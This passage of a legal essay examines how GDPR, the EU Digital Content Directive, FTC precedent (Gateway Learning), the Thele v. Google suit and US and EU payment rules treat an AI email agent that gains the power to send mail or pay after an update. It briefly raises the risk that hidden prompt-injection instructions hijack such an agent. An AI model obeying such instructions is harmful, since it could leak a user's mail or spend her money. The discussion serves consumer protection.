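The company could also argue that sending is a new purpose compatible with the old one. When the new use doesn't rest on consent, the GDPR requires companies to consider the link between the purposes, the context in which they collected the data, how sensitive it is, the possible consequences and any safeguards. Drafting and sending are closely linked, but the other factors mostly favour Ana. She gave mailbox access to a tool that kept its drafts there, some of her letters are about her health, and nobody can recall an email once a stranger has received it. A safeguard such as asking her before sending each email would help the company's case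 a good deal. Even if the purposes are compatible, the company has to tell her about the new one before using her data for it.

A company can't choose its legal basis for processing personal data retroactively. If it asks Ana to consent to sending and she refuses, the EDPB would not let it then claim that the contract covered sending all along, because asking people for consent while relying on another basis is unfair to them.

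Health data is a particular problem for any service that reads a mailbox. The GDPR forbids processing it unless an exception applies, and a contract is not one. For Ana's letters from her doctor, the company will probably need explicit consent, meaning an express statement rather than a click that implies agreement. Her consent doesn't cover her sister's news, so the company needs another legal ground to process that, and it may struggle to find one if the news concerns her sister's health.

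The GDPR also covers only what happens to personal data. If an agent gains the power to order furniture, it may share only a name and an address that the shop needs anyway, and the user's complaint is about the money the agent spent.

### How a company may change a digital service

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), usually called the Digital Content Directive, regulates the change itself, whatever data it involves. It also covers many services that people pay for with personal data instead of money. Article 19 applies when a company supplies a service over a period of time and changes it more than it must to keep the service as the contract and the law require. A repair to a security hole usually falls outside the article, but a new sending function doesn't. The company has to work through these steps:

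1. Check that the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. Make the change at no extra cost to the consumer.
3. Tell her about it clearly and comprehensibly.
4. Decide whether the change harms her access to the service or her use of it, and whether the harm is more than minor. If not, the company has done enough.
5. If so, tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. The message must describe the change, give its date and explain her right to leave.
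6. Let her end the contract free of charge within 30 days of getting the message or of the change, whichever comes later.

She loses the right to leave if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and the old version still works as it should. In that case the message has to tell her about this option instead.

Suppose the company emails Ana on 1 March about a harmful change that takes effect on 1 April. She has until 1 May to leave. If the company doesn't tell her about the change until 10 June, she has until 10 July, so a late notice doesn't shorten her time to leave.

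The update to Ana's drafting tool may fail at the first step. A contract term such as "we may change the service at any time" allows the change but gives no reason for it. The directive's preamble lists adapting to new technology or to a larger number of users as examples of valid reasons, and wanting to add a feature isn't obviously similar. The update certainly fails at the third step, because "improved email handling" doesn't make clear that the tool can now send mail. Google's email about the July 2025 Gemini change would have been harder to judge, since it named the apps but left many readers unsure what would happen.

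### Whether an added power harms the consumer

Whether Ana can leave depends on the fourth step. Article 19 seems to have been written for changes that remove features, and Ana has lost nothing in the ordinary sense. Her drafts still arrive, and the tool does more than before. A company could reasonably argue that a consumer who ignores an extra function is no worse off.

This argument is good when the new function is off until Ana turns it on, but much weaker when the function inherits an approval she gave to something safer. After the update, she must either check each action or accept the risk of prompt injection. She no longer has the service she was using, which was a drafting tool she could safely leave unsupervised.

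According to the preamble, the harm should be judged objectively, by the nature and purpose of the service and the features that are normal for its type. The test is therefore whether an ordinary user would find a drafting tool worse if it could also send mail without asking, regardless of whether Ana is unusually anxious. Most users would probably think so, at least until they found the setting that turns off automatic sending. If that setting is easy to find, a court could call the harm minor.

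Even if Ana wins this argument, the remedy is a poor fit, because she wants to refuse one power and Article 19 entitles her to give up the whole service. But a company can remove that right by offering her the old version, which here means a drafting tool that can't send. The directive therefore gives companies that want to keep their customers a reason to offer much the same choice, "Keep drafts, block sending", that a client following SchemaCaps would have offered.

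The European Union intended its rules on modifying digital services to be fully harmonized, so a member state generally can't require companies to get a consumer's agreement before each change.

If Ana gets a proper notice under Article 19 of the directive and keeps using the service, the change can take effect without any reply from her, but her silence isn't consent under the GDPR. A company that follows Article 19 may therefore have changed its contract and still lack permission to use her data in the new way. It could argue that sending is now part of the contract and so necessary to perform it, but Mondaq's summary of the EDPB's guidance warns against relying on terms that one side has imposed.

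### Changing the rules after the game

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 19. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices changes under a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Its first case about a material change to a privacy policy was against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading courses. Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or loan customers' information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting customers' names, addresses and telephone numbers, and their children's ages and sex, to marketers. In June it rewrote the policy to permit this without telling existing customers, and it kept renting the information it had collected under the old promise until 1 July.

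The FTC charged that Gateway's original promises were false, that applying the new policy to old information was unfair, and that not telling customers about the change was deceptive because the old policy had said Gateway would notify them. The second charge matters most here because it doesn't depend on whether Gateway meant to keep its promise when it made it. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said, "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played."

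Gateway settled the case, giving up the $4,608 it had earned and admitting no violation. Under the final order, the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp* (2004), the company could apply a material policy change to information it already held only if the customer expressly opted in. The FTC (2004) had criticized Gateway for changing its policy without sufficient notice, but under the order notice alone was not enough. The order bound only Gateway and was due to expire in September 2024 unless the government sued over a violation.

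In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI. They warned that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts sharing customers' data or training AI on it and tells them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. They noted that switching services can be hard, so customers who joined because of a promise may be stuck when the company drops it. They also cited a 2023 case against a genetic testing company that had expanded the types of third parties it could share earlier customers' data with. The FTC must still prove each case, because the warning isn't a rule and staff said only that such conduct may be unfair or deceptive.

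If the company had told Ana that drafts would stay in her mailbox until she sent them, switching on sending under her old approval would look much like what Gateway did. But Gateway rented out information for its own profit, while Ana's company added a function that some users want. The FTC's cases also concern data a company has already collected, so a company may change its policy for the future if it is open about it. Taken literally, this rule would protect the mail Ana already has but not the mail she receives next week. That makes little sense for an agent, because she gave one continuing permission that covered both. It would be better to apply the principle to the approval itself, so that the company can't reinterpret it.

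### Thele v. Google

A pending lawsuit in California shows how hard it can be for users to challenge an added power in court. Two users sued Google in 2025, alleging that it used to let people opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet but then switched it on by default. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026 because the users hadn't shown that Gemini had harmed them, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

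The judge didn't decide whether the users had consented, because federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete injury. The complaint listed financial, medical and other information that Gemini "could have" accessed, but didn't identify any that it did access. Wen, a lawyer who analysed the ruling, concludes that plaintiffs must allege what an AI tool did, not only what it could do. The judge also refused to consider an order against Google, because the users could remove any future risk by turning the feature off.

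The judge dismissed the claims but allowed the users to amend their complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026), and they did so in August. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reports that the amended complaint accuses Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan private emails, messages and video chats while presenting it as opt-in. This is the latest reported step in the case, and the claims about Google's conduct remain allegations.

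Under the July reasoning, Ana would have no federal case if her drafting tool could send her mail to strangers but hadn't. She could sue only after a leak, and only if she found out about it. The point about turning the feature off is fair for people who know enough to sue, but someone who has never heard of a new power can't switch it off. European regulators don't have to wait for an injury, because a company needs a legal basis before it starts processing data. But the GDPR regulates what companies do with data, and adding a sending function may not count as doing anything new with it until the function is used.

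### Payments by someone who already has access

An agent that gains the power to make payments raises the question of who bears the loss from one the user didn't want. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts and limits consumers' losses from unauthorized ones. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority, as agency law uses the term, and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

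However, if the consumer gave that person her card, code or other means of access, the person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. Under the official commentary, this exception makes the consumer fully liable when a relative or co-worker goes beyond what she allowed.

Suppose an American user gives an AI company her bank login so that its agent can check her balance, and an update then lets the agent pay bills. She never authorized the company to make payments. Under Regulation E, however, she probably has to bear them rather than the bank until she objects, though she could try to recover the money from the company. The rule makes some sense for a co-worker, whom she chose and can watch, but less for software that a company updates overnight. It's also unclear how the rule applies when a stranger hijacks the agent with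 hidden instructions, since she never gave the stranger access.

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and the bank normally has to refund an unauthorized one. For most online payments, the bank must also show the payer the amount and the payee and tie her authentication to both. If either changes, the authentication is no longer valid. If a user approves a payment of 62 euros to a railway, her approval doesn't cover a payment of 75 euros or a payment to someone else, even if her agent is later updated.

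This is the most exact legal rule on asking the user again, but it has exceptions. Banks may skip the check for online payments of up to 30 euros, within a cumulative limit, and for payees the customer has listed as trusted. A merchant with a standing mandate can also collect later payments without a new check. An agent that learns to shop could spend a fair amount through these exceptions before anyone asked the user again.

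The EU is replacing the directive. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a provisional deal on a new regulation and directive. The deal includes a long transition, so the existing rules still govern payments.

### Guidance written for agents

Regulators have begun to publish guidance on AI agents, but it is mostly advice to organizations. In January 2026 the UK Information Commissioner's Office warned that companies might define an agent's purposes too broadly to cover open-ended tasks. A purpose as broad as "handling your email" means fewer requests for new consent later, but it also makes the first consent less likely to be valid.

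Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published the same month, advises organizations to limit an agent's tools and access beforehand and to decide at which points a person must approve its actions. This approach resembles an effect ceiling. In the United States, the standards agency NIST asked in a February 2026 concept paper how permissions could be updated when an agent's circumstances change. The paper leaves that question open, although it is the one consumers would most like answered.

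### The standards compared

| Rule | Which change counts | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, consent | A new purpose, or considerably different processing | New, specific consent beforehand | The company has no legal ground for the new processing |
| GDPR, contract | Processing the service doesn't need | Another legal ground, and notice of any new purpose | The same |
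| Digital Content Directive | Any change beyond upkeep | A valid reason in the contract, no extra cost and clear notice, plus a way out or the old version if the harm is more than minor | The company had no right to make the change |
| FTC, following Gateway | A material change applied to data already collected | Express opt-in | The FTC may bring a case |
| Regulation E | None, until the consumer tells her bank to stop | Nothing before then | The consumer usually bears the loss |
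| EU payment rules | A different amount or payee | New authentication, with exceptions | The bank usually bears the loss |

Ana's company could meet most of the requirements in the first four rows with one email, sent a month before the update. It would tell her that the assistant will be able to send mail, explain why, and say that her drafting tool will stay as it is, free of charge, unless she turns sending on. If she ignored the email, she would keep her drafts and the company would not have to prove that she had consented to sending. If she turned sending on, the company would have a record of a specific choice, made on a screen that dealt only with sending. It would still need her explicit consent for the letters from her doctor, and her sister would not have consented at all.
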